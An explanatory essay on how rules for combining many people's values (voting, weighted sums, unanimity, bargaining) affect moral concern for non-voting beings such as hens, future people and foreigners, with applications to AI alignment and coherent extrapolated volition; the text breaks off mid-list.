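# Does Combining Many People's Values Widen or Narrow Moral Concern?

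## What it means to pool values, and what counts as wider concern

Groups often have to combine many people's differing values into a single decision. Legislatures do this by voting, families by arguing, and AI companies by training chatbots on ratings from people who disagree about what makes a good answer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such procedures, has traditionally focused on how to combine participants' views. But most decisions also affect beings who take no part in them, such as animals, people not yet born, and foreigners without a vote. Combining many people's values might give these beings more or less consideration than a typical participant would.

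In an invented example, nine households in a housing co-operative buy their eggs together from a farm that keeps its hens in cages. Cage-free eggs would cost the co-operative $90 more a year, or $10 a household. Five households do not care about hens at all. Three care somewhat, and each would pay up to $20 a year to get the birds out of their cages. One cares a great deal and would pay $60. The households agree on all the facts and differ only in how much they value the hens. The co-operative's decision will depend on how it combines those values. Judging whether the result shows "wider" concern also requires deciding what concern means and what to compare the result with.

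### Coverage, weight and protection

Moral concern is the degree to which a decision takes a being's interests into account for that being's own sake. A household that wants cage-free eggs because they taste better may help the hens, but it shows no moral concern for them. The phrase "for its own sake" comes from the philosophy of moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Kant's argument that cruelty to animals may teach people to mistreat one another does not show moral concern for animals, because it opposes cruelty for the sake of humans.

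Concern has three measures: coverage (which beings count at all), weight (how much each one's interests count against the interests of others), and protection (how firmly a decision shields a being from being sacrificed for others). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates having some moral status from the strength of the reasons that status creates. It treats a very strong presumption against interference (killing, experimenting, causing suffering) as the main mark of full status. A being can be protected from one kind of interference but not another. For example, someone might hold that there is a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it.

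Ordinary moral judgment also seems to distinguish between these measures. Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, describe a study in which 918 people imagined an outbreak threatening 100 individuals of some species. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect ten healthy members of the same species, who would die. When the victims were human, 65% of participants said that no number of lives saved would justify this. The figure was 36% for dogs and 25% for pigs. Most participants therefore thought pigs could be sacrificed for other pigs, though they still treated the choice as morally significant.

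A smaller study of 124 participants statistically separated reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many. The reluctance was far weaker for animals than for humans, but the wish to save the many did not differ significantly. Because these dilemmas set animals against animals, they don't measure how people weigh a pig against a human. In a further study that did compare the two, about 84% thought it right to kill ten pigs to save 100 humans, and about 4% thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs.

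A single decision can widen concern on one measure and narrow it on another. Suppose a research committee forbids all experiments on dogs and ignores harm to fish. It then replaces these rules with one that counts harm to any vertebrate and allows an experiment if its expected benefits exceed the total harm. Fish gain coverage and some weight, but dogs lose the protection they had. Reporting only that the committee "now considers more animals" would be accurate but would leave out the loss to dogs.

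Early psychological studies of people's "moral circle", the set of beings a person cares about, classed each being as either inside or outside the circle. *Moral expansiveness short form*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures moral concern, explains that later scales replaced this with graded concern, running from basic moral rights up to obligations that override all others.

### Whose values go in

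A party is a person or model whose values go into the pool. An outsider is a being whom the decision affects but who is not a party. In the co-operative, the households are parties and the hens are outsiders, so the hens' interests can affect the decision only if some households care about them. Outsiders can also be people. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers. Passengers like to arrive quickly, while everyone else, who has no say in how the car drives, would prefer that it burn less energy.

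Baum's paper is about proposals to have AI systems follow the values of society instead of values their designers pick. Its argument is that society has no single view waiting to be discovered, so that anyone who attempts this must make three choices:

- Standing: whose views does the process include?
- Measurement: how does it find out what those views are?
- Aggregation: how does it combine them?

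Standing determines whose values are pooled. Baum imagines robots taking over livestock farms. If the robots learn their values only from humans, they could treat the animals as they are treated now, or worse if the callousness of farm management replaces the empathy of farmhands. If they also learn from the livestock, they may find ways to treat the animals better, though this might reduce the supply of meat and eggs. Livestock with standing are no longer outsiders, but someone must still work out what they want without being able to survey them.

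How people's values are measured may matter a great deal for farmed animals. In November 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts the vote in favour at 61%, yet cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs Californians consumed. The first figure is a share of voters and the second a share of eggs, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain much of it.

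Their model shows how a person could do both without contradiction. Suppose each unit of caged eggs anyone buys bothers a person by an amount λ, measured in money, which is zero for people who do not care. Let p be the extra price of cage-free eggs and N the number of other people buying caged ones.

- A shopper who switches to cage-free eggs pays p and removes one unit of caged eggs from the market. Switching is worthwhile only if λ is at least p.
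- A caged-egg buyer who votes for a ban also accepts the extra price p, but a successful ban removes everyone's caged eggs, N + 1 units in all. Supporting it is worthwhile if λ is at least p/(N + 1).

With an extra price of $2 and 999 other buyers, the shopper must care $2 worth about each unit, while the voter need care only a fifth of a cent's worth. A vote can therefore reflect concern that is too weak to change what someone buys. This may not be the whole explanation. Vukina and colleagues acknowledge an earlier experiment that found no support for it and some support for two other explanations: shoppers mistake ordinary eggs for cage-free ones, and people conform to what they learn others are doing. Either way, a system that learned Californians' values from their receipts would draw very different conclusions about their concern for hens than one that learned from their votes.

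Other outsiders face the same difficulty. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ran from −6%, at which later events matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Some of that spread reflects what the studies asked about (money in some, health in others), but Baum attributes much of it to how they asked. The framing of a single question can also matter. The 65% who would never sacrifice ten humans had read the vaccine story. When Kahane and Caviola asked the question abstractly in a separate study, the figure was 46.5%.

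Aggregation is the choice that most discussions of pooling have in mind, and the co-operative has several options.

- It could vote, and cage-free eggs would lose by five households to four.
- It could add up what the change is worth to every household, and then it would buy them, since $120 exceeds $90.
- It could require unanimity, and then any one of the five indifferent households could keep things as they are.
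- The members could bargain, with the four who care offering to cover the whole cost.
- They could discuss the question first, and some of them might change their minds.
- They could train a model on every household's past choices and let it place the orders.

That last option is close to ordinary practice in AI. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a scoring model to predict their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when the raters disagree, this step is a way of settling the disagreement as well as estimating preferences, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that consensus, equal weighting, deliberation and the other methods each encode a different view of what matters.

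Someone has to make all three choices before the process starts. A process can revisit them later, but only under the rules it began with. As Seth Baum notes, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Recent proposals have the same limit. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes using juries to update an AI system's values, acknowledges that the make-up of the jury, the selection of questions and the voting rule all embed moral decisions. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views cannot avoid deep moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. A designer who thinks of pooling as neutral may therefore exclude outsiders without noticing that this was a decision.

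### Wider than what?

Claims that moral concern is "wider" often don't say what it is wider than. One possible comparison is with an earlier time. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) say a community's circle has expanded if it now gives more consideration to some beings who previously had less than full consideration. Their definition leaves open whether the change is an improvement, so two people can agree that a circle has grown even if one of them thinks the growth is a mistake.

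It also counts only gains. Anthis and Paez call this gross expansion and distinguish it from net expansion, which subtracts the losses. They show that the subtraction is awkward because the result can depend on whether we count groups or individuals. If a society stops caring about a group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each, its circle has grown by one group but shrunk by 800 individuals.

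It is more useful to compare a pooled decision with what someone else would have decided. Suppose the co-operative adds up its members' values and buys the cage-free eggs. That shows wider concern than the typical household, which cares nothing for hens, but narrower concern than the most inclusive household, which might have preferred hens with an outdoor run, or no eggs at all. If a manager would otherwise have done the ordering alone, whether pooling widens or narrows concern depends on that manager's values.

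None of these comparisons is the correct one, but some are more informative than others. A pooled result that falls between its members' views must be narrower than the most inclusive view and wider than the least inclusive, so comparing it with either extreme settles the answer in advance. The typical member is a fairer comparison, but "typical" could mean the median or the mean, and the two can differ. The median household of the nine would pay nothing for the hens, while the mean is about $13 because one household cares so much.

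In practice, the lone decision-maker matters most as a comparison where pooling would replace one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small number of people still make many of the consequential choices in AI development. In Baum's terms, a developer who picks a system's values alone is the only one with standing. That developer could be a committed vegan or someone who has never thought about hens. Evidence that pooled values show wider concern than those of a typical member of the public therefore does not establish that they show wider concern than the developer's.

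### Two expectations

Some people expect pooling to correct parochial views, because people have different blind spots. One person may forget about fish and another about people who live downstream, but a process that draws on both has a chance of including each group. Baum calls a broader version of this the "wise crowd" justification, the idea that drawing on many people's ethics might reduce the effect of humanity's flaws. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after much further reflection. He similarly hoped that people who developed their values together would feel social pressure to be nice.

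Baum sees two difficulties with claiming that crowds reach better values. First, the claim needs a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. Coverage, weight and protection can measure how wide concern is, but they cannot establish that wider concern is better. Second, the claim may be false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case pooling would spread those preferences. Groups are also prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, which by definition do not include the outsiders considered here.

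The rival expectation is that pooling keeps only what nobody disputes. The classic version comes from the political scientist Arild Underdal, who studied international negotiations and called it the law of the least ambitious program. As Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, if a joint policy needs every important party's consent, and each party considers only its own payoff, the group can do no more than its least enthusiastic member will accept. Beings that only a few parties care about would be the first to be left out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that if "human values" means only what fits everyone's preferences at once, the set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things.

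Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the standard method of training on human comparisons ranks answers by how well they do on average against the alternatives. This gives nobody a veto, but it still tends to favour an answer that most people find acceptable over one that some strongly support and others strongly oppose. A firm stand on farmed animals could easily divide people in this way.

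The law has limits, which are the subject of Hovi and Sprinz's article. Many bodies decide by majority, and reluctant parties sometimes accept compensation. A veto can also give control to the most enthusiastic party instead of the least, when an existing agreement continues unless everyone consents to end it. If the co-operative had already been buying cage-free eggs under such a rule, the one household that cares most could have kept them on the order.

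Both expectations could hold for the same group, since a result can be wider than the typical member's view and still much narrower than what the most inclusive member wanted. The real disagreement is over whether the parties' blind spots differ and how much power the rule gives to those who object. Pooling is least likely to correct a blind spot that everyone shares. If all nine households were indifferent to hens, no vote, sum or bargain among them would produce any concern for the hens. Someone would have to change a household's mind or represent the hens.

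## How the rule for combining values decides who is counted

When some parties care about an outsider, the rule for combining values determines whether their concern has any effect. Suppose five parties are considering a reform that would leave each of them 1 unit worse off and give a group of outsiders 10 units of benefit in total. Each party gives the outsiders a weight. A weight of 1 means the party cares about a unit of benefit to them as much as a unit to itself, 0 means it is indifferent, and a negative weight means it wants them to be worse off. A party's net value from the reform is therefore 10 times its weight, minus 1.

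Under unanimity, the reform passes only if every party's net value is positive. Under majority rule, it passes if at least three of the five parties have a positive net value. Under a weighted sum, which here counts all five parties equally, it passes if the net values total more than zero.

| Weights on the outsiders | Net values | Total | Weighted sum | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
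| 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | −1, −1, −1, +1, +7 | +5 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | +2, +2, +2, −1, −1 | +4 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 | +1, +1, +1, +1, −9 | −5 | fails | passes | fails |

A party favours the reform when the weight it gives the outsiders is above 0.1, which is the cost to the party divided by the benefit to the outsiders. The reform passes under unanimity if the lowest of the five weights is above 0.1, under majority rule if the median is, and under the sum if the mean is. So in a yes-or-no choice like this one, summing can produce wider concern than the median party has, but never wider than the parties' average.

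The sum does best for outsiders when a few parties care a great deal about them, as in the top row, because strong concern pulls the mean above the median. Strong hostility pulls the mean below the median, as in the bottom row, where one party's ill will outweighs the mild goodwill of four others. The sum can also be narrower than voting even when nobody is hostile. With weights of 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0 and 0, the reform wins by three votes to two, but its total is −1.4 because its supporters gain only 0.2 each and its opponents lose 1 each.

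The same arithmetic decides which groups are protected when there are several groups of outsiders. Suppose the parties consider one such reform for dogs, one for pigs and one for fish. All five parties put a weight of 0.2 on dogs, three put 0.3 on pigs, and one puts 0.8 on fish. All other weights are zero. Unanimity protects only dogs, because they are the only group all five parties care about. Majority voting protects dogs and pigs, and summing the parties' values protects all three groups.

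Voting can give the same result as adding up gains and losses if parties get different numbers of votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that total utility is highest when each person's voting weight is proportional to what they stand to gain or lose. In the top row of the table, the reform would get eight votes for and three against.

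Ordinary majority voting ignores strength of feeling even when the parties choose a level of protection instead of voting yes or no. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. If five parties would ideally spend $0, $0, $10, $40 and $100 on protecting hens, $10 wins, and it would still win if the party with the highest figure wanted to spend $10,000 instead.

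This apparent weakness has an advantage. A rule that responds to one party's intense concern for fish will also respond to a party that pretends to have it, so a sum depends on parties reporting their weights honestly, and they may have reason not to. When three parties have weights of 0.12, any one of them could save the reform by claiming a weight of 0.3, which would bring the total to +0.4. Balinski and Laraki studied a general form of this problem, in which judges give grades and each wants the collective grade to be as close as possible to their own. They found that, among methods that meet some basic conditions, the only ones under which judges never gain by misreporting are those that choose the grade at a fixed place in the order, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. Under the mean, judges can gain by misreporting.

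### Why the default matters

So far the default has been no protection. Suppose instead that the protection is already in force and the five parties are deciding whether to repeal it. Four have a weight of 0 and the fifth has a weight of 0.2. Majority rule would lead to repeal by four votes to one. Adding up the parties' values would also lead to repeal, since keeping the protection has a total value of −3. But if repeal needs unanimity, the fifth party can preserve the protection alone, just as the keenest household in the egg co-operative could have kept an existing cage-free order.

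Unanimity was the narrowest rule when the protection was new, but it is the widest here, where the protection already exists. The claim that unanimity leads to the lowest common denominator therefore depends on outsiders starting with no protection. That is often a reasonable assumption, but it does not follow from the rule itself.

Majority rule does not favour either side in this way. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and never counts a voter's shift towards an option against it, while letting any such shift break a tie. Requiring a supermajority to change the default gives up the equal treatment of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

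One could argue for a similar presumption in favour of beings who cannot vote, but requiring unanimity to change a law preserves harmful laws as well as protective ones. If a law permits battery cages and only a unanimous vote can change it, one indifferent party can keep the hens in cages. And if a protection lapses every ten years unless all five parties renew it, a lone defender can no longer preserve it, because any one of the other four can end it.

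### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The best-known theoretical defence of weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived the sum from assumptions that do not mention adding anything up. In the version set out by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, they are:

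- Each individual's evaluation of risky prospects follows expected utility theory. This means that we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect is always the one whose outcomes have the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
- The moral evaluation of those prospects follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle.)

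Given these assumptions, the moral value of a prospect must be a weighted sum of its utilities for the individuals.

The core of the proof compares two gambles on a coin toss. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both gambles give each person an even chance of getting the fruit they like or a coconut, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall.

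In expected utility theory, the value of each gamble is the average value of its two outcomes. If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. The value of pleasing only Ann is her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight in the sum.

Voting on reforms one at a time can defeat a package that every party wants. Suppose there are five groups of outsiders, and each of the five parties gives a weight of 0.8 to a different group and 0 to the rest. Each group has its own reform, on the same terms as before. Every reform loses by four votes to one. Yet if all five passed, each party would gain 7 from the reform it cares about and lose a total of 4 from the others, leaving it 3 ahead. Adding up the parties' gains and losses avoids this mistake, since each reform has a total of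 +3. The parties might also avoid it by trading votes or using a formal method such as Nash bargaining.

A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the same reasoning to an AI built to act on everyone's combined preferences, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. The post argues that the AI could make a choice that is bad for everyone if it combines their preferences in any way other than a weighted sum.

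The theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. Harsanyi's original version used a weaker Pareto principle, on which two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this version does not guarantee positive weights, so a person's interests could count for nothing or even count against an outcome. The stronger principle guarantees that the weights are positive, but not that they are equal. Equal treatment requires a further assumption of impartiality and some way of comparing one person's well-being with another's.

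Whether any weights are correct is a separate dispute. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view no weighting is correct, yet an AI system that has to act must still favour some values over others. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have found the right weights. It is a weaker reason to prefer votes or vetoes, because those also settle conflicts between values, but without stating the weights.

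Amartya Sen objected on different grounds, pointing out that the utilities in the theorem represent how individuals should rank risky prospects and need not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a higher total utility (about 4.5) than one person with 10 and another with none (about 3.2). Maximising total utility then gives priority to the worse off instead of simply maximising total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. But giving priority to the worse off may well be better for outsiders, provided that the sum includes them.

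The theorem does not help with that condition, because the Pareto principle refers to "everyone" and someone has to decide who that is. Hens' utilities go into the sum directly if hens are included, but if only the parties are, a choice can be better for every party and terrible for the hens.

### Preferences about other people

The weight each party gives to outsiders is a preference about how others fare. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such preferences should be included in the sum.

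Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he based morality on goodwill towards others and argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. In the bottom row of the table, excluding these preferences would change the hostile party's weight from −0.8 to 0. The total would rise from −5 to +3, and the reform would pass.

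The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further. BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short introduction to the topic, explains that he separated personal preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that equal consideration requires us to respect the first kind and ignore the second, because otherwise we count some people twice, once for what they want and again for what others want for them. This argument excludes kind external preferences as well as cruel ones.

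Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, works through a case in which a society of two people must choose between x and y. Person 1 cares only about their own welfare, while person 2 also cares about person 1's welfare, giving it half the weight of their own.

| Option | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | Total welfare | Total including person 2's concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
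| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher under x. Adding person 2's concern for person 1 changes the choice to y, but only because it makes person 1's welfare count one and a half times. Ng would therefore leave such concern out of the sum. He would still include any happiness person 2 feels when person 1 does well, because that happiness is part of person 2's own welfare.

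To show that people can care about others even when it doesn't make them happier, Ng imagines a devil who makes you press one of two buttons. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt cannot affect your happiness. Ng expects most people would still press the second button.

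Ng also reports that by 1995 Harsanyi favoured excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. What this would do to outsiders depends on whether they have a place of their own in the sum. Ng's reasoning requires that they do, because we can only count someone's welfare twice if we have already counted it once. In the five-party example there are two possibilities:

- If the outsiders are in the sum, their benefit of 10 exceeds the total cost of 5, and the reform passes whatever the parties think of them.
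- If the outsiders are not in the sum, the only thing left to count is the cost. The total is −5 in every row of the table, and no amount of concern can change it.

Dworkin's rule prevents favouritism among people who are all included in the sum, but hens are not included, and for them it removes the only way their interests could influence the result. Ng's exception for feelings would not fully restore that influence. It would count how much caged hens upset people, not the hens' own interests, so hens whose suffering upsets nobody would get nothing from it.

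Over-counting is still a worry when outsiders are not themselves included as parties. Suppose a reform would benefit outsiders by 10, and 50 parties each give the outsiders' welfare a weight of 0.2. Together the parties value that benefit at 100, so the reform passes even though they lose 50 in total. Each of them willingly accepts the loss. Someone who thinks the outsiders' welfare should count exactly once will regard this as a mistake, because the benefit of 10 is smaller than the loss of 50.

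Excluding preferences about others can also seem attractive because it protects personal freedom. In 1970 Sen described two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each has the right to decide whether to read it, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, though both would prefer the reverse.

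The conflict disappears if we don't count each person's preferences about what the other reads. But a vegetarian's wish that the neighbours would stop buying caged eggs is also a preference about what other people do. A rule that ignores such preferences would exclude it unless we first decide that what happens to a hen is not the buyer's private business.

### What Arrow's theorem implies about outsiders

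Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, is the most famous result about combining values. Arrow considered methods that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. No such method can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so that if it places x above y and y above z, it also places x above z.
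- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- There is no dictator whose preferences always prevail.

None of these conditions concerns outsiders, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a pooled result to be narrow. For example, a method that breaks the last condition could make a committed vegan the dictator. The theorem also does not apply when there are only two options, because majority rule then meets all five conditions. The five parties had only two options, so the theorem does not explain why the reform in the top row lost the vote.

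The theorem can matter for which outsiders benefit. Suppose three parties can together protect only one group: farmed animals, future people or foreigners. The first party ranks them in that order. The second prefers future people, then foreigners, then animals, and the third prefers foreigners, then animals, then future people. Majorities of two to one prefer animals to future people, future people to foreigners, and foreigners to animals. If the parties vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left until last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses which group is protected, though the amount of protection stays the same.

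Arrow's framework matters mainly because it leaves out how strongly people feel. In the top row of the table, two parties rank the reform above the status quo and three rank it below. If the keenest party's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.11, every ranking would stay the same, but the total would fall from +5 to −1.9. A method that uses only rankings must give the same result in both cases, whereas the sum favors the reform in the first and the status quo in the second.

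Sen showed that Arrow's problem can be solved if we can compare people's gains and losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can then add up welfare or use maximin, which picks the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Being able to compare people in this way allows wider concern but does not ensure it. If maximin counts only the five parties, it rejects all three reforms in the table, because each would leave some party worse off than under the status quo. If it also counts the outsiders, and they are worse off than any of the parties, it could favour them more strongly than a sum would.

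### Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

Groups often have to decide on several connected moral claims at once, and majority voting can then produce positions that contradict each other. Suppose three people vote on whether fish farms should have to stun fish before killing them, and on the reasons for requiring it.

| | The suffering of fish matters for its own sake | If it matters, farms should have to stun fish | Farms should have to stun fish |
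|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | no | yes | no |
| Person 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the group contradicts itself by accepting that fish suffering matters and that this would be enough to require stunning, then voting against stunning. The fish gain protection if the group votes on the reasons and follows the logic, but not if it votes only on whether to require stunning.

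Voting on reasons doesn't always protect outsiders better than voting on conclusions. Suppose three people agree that fish deserve protection if they feel pain or have complex social lives, and not otherwise. One thinks fish feel pain but don't have complex social lives, another thinks the reverse, and the third thinks neither is true. A majority rejects each reason, yet a majority thinks fish deserve protection. The group therefore protects fish if it votes on the conclusion, but not if it votes on the reasons.

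Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other rules besides majority voting have this problem. They considered groups that vote on two independent propositions and on a third that combines them with "and", "or" or "if". No rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual views, always give a complete and consistent answer, treat all people equally, and treat every proposition in the same way, so that the group's view of each depends only on who accepts it.

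A group that requires unanimity will never contradict itself, but it may take a position on very few questions. Requiring a larger majority has a similar effect. In the example about stunning fish, contradictions become impossible if a proposition needs more than two-thirds support. With three people, that means all three must agree, so the group takes no position on any of the claims and the default applies to the fish.

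### Do people share any values at all?

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix argues that effectively no values fit everyone's preferences. This argument about unanimity has a second step, which is that any values we do all share, such as fairness or welfare, must be too abstract to guide an AI system. LaCroix concludes that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible at any useful level of detail.

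According to the paper, the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more people join. This is plausible if overlap means unanimous agreement. If each person independently had a 99% chance of accepting some protection for animals, a group of 100 would accept it unanimously about 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts. Real people's views are not independent, so the true decline would be slower, but for almost any proposal, a group the size of humanity will include someone who objects.

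Even a single decision-maker faces a similar problem if every moral consideration can veto an option. Baum and Slavkovik describe a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child. Removing the post hides an important historical document, and leaving it up raises concerns about the child's dignity. The system may leave the post up if an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, but it may rule out both options if a single objection is enough to reject one.

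However, the conclusion does not extend to other rules. In the top two rows of the five-party table, not all the parties care about the outsiders, but the weighted sum still protects them. In the second row, a majority vote does too. Requiring even slightly less than unanimity can make a large difference. If only 95% of the group of 1,000 had to accept the protection, it would almost always pass. Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in different opinion groups, is also less strict than a veto, although a group that almost entirely disagrees can still block a proposal.

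People can sometimes agree unanimously on a decision even when they share none of the values behind it. When each of the five parties cared about a different group of outsiders, all five would still have voted for the package that protected every group, because each gained more from its own reform than it lost from the others. A lack of shared values would therefore limit a group that considers each protection separately, but not necessarily one that can combine them.

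None of this refutes LaCroix's main claim, that there is no single set of human values for an AI system to adopt. LaCroix instead proposes continuing negotiation among the people who build AI systems and those whom the systems affect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject simply adding up preferences, and propose that AI systems follow standards that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. If "agreed" means that each stakeholder can refuse, the stakeholder least concerned about outsiders can veto any new protection for them. How much that matters will depend on what the stakeholders can trade, and on how the AI system treats outsiders until the stakeholders agree.

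## Beings who have no vote: animals, future people and AI systems

Adding more parties to a decision does not give a say to those still left out. Suppose an egg co-operative of nine households votes five to four against the hens' interests, then grows to ninety households with the same mix of views. The vote is now 50 to 40 against the hens. If the farm then halves the size of its cages, the hens will be much worse off, but the vote will change only if some households learn of it and care.

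Adding people to the pool helps outsiders only if the newcomers care more about those outsiders than existing members do. Some people without a vote, such as children, can rely on voters' concern. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum suggests that excluding children may do little damage because their parents have a say and invest heavily in them. People who will live 300 years from now have no parents among today's voters. Researchers have used a voting game, described later, to test how much people will give up for later generations. Outsiders count in the pool only if its members care about them or someone has the job of speaking for them.

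### Who decides who may vote?

A group could vote on whether to admit new members, but it would first have to decide who can vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius gives the example of a referendum on Northern Ireland in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. An old-style Unionist would want the whole United Kingdom to vote, while an Irish nationalist would consider that a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be committed democrats, and a vote to choose between the electorates would raise the same problem.

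In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini lists three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision: all and only those who are affected by it, who are subject to it, or who share national, social or cultural ties. Hens have no such ties to the households, and it is a stretch to call them subjects of a rule they cannot understand or obey. But the decision plainly affects them, so the all-affected principle gives them the strongest case for a say.

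Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, defended a very broad version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under narrower versions, we can't know who is entitled to take part until someone has made the decision. Suppose a town is considering a dam that would cut off a village's water. If the town votes no, the village carries on as before, so on a narrow reading the decision didn't affect the villagers and they had no right to take part. To avoid this, the principle has to cover everyone whom any of the options might affect. But someone also chose the options, and a different list might have affected different people. If the principle has to cover them too, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

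*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't mark off one electorate from another, which is what people wanted it for. It adds that the principle excludes people as well as including them. A member of the co-operative who eats no eggs might lose their vote because the choice of eggs does not affect them, even if they care a great deal about hens.

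If the right to vote comes from having something at stake, it is also not obvious that everyone should have an equal say. According to Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, influence in proportion to stakes fits best with the idea that democracy adds up interests. On that view, the hens might easily outweigh the households, which each stand to lose $10 a year.

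Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory. One reason to doubt the all-affected principle is that being affected by a decision may not entitle someone to vote on it. In Robert Nozick's well-known example, a woman's choice among several suitors deeply affects them all, but they don't get to vote on it. The suitors might still have a claim to some consideration. For hens, that claim is more useful than a vote, which they could not use, but someone would still have to work out what consideration hens are due.

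### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for pooling the values of all humanity raises the same question about whom to include. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should treat him as wanting box B. The AI would model everyone's mind, estimate how their wishes would change, and act where the results agreed. The strength of a preference would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

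Under the proposal, the starting group would include only living humans, but they could admit others. Chimpanzees, for example, would become citizens if a majority of people's extrapolated wishes favoured it. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that people might one day recognise as crimes.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page by Yudkowsky, gives three reasons for not including other mammals from the start:

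- Including them might be a mistake, and one that would be hard to undo. If it is right to include them, people's extrapolated wishes should lead there anyway.
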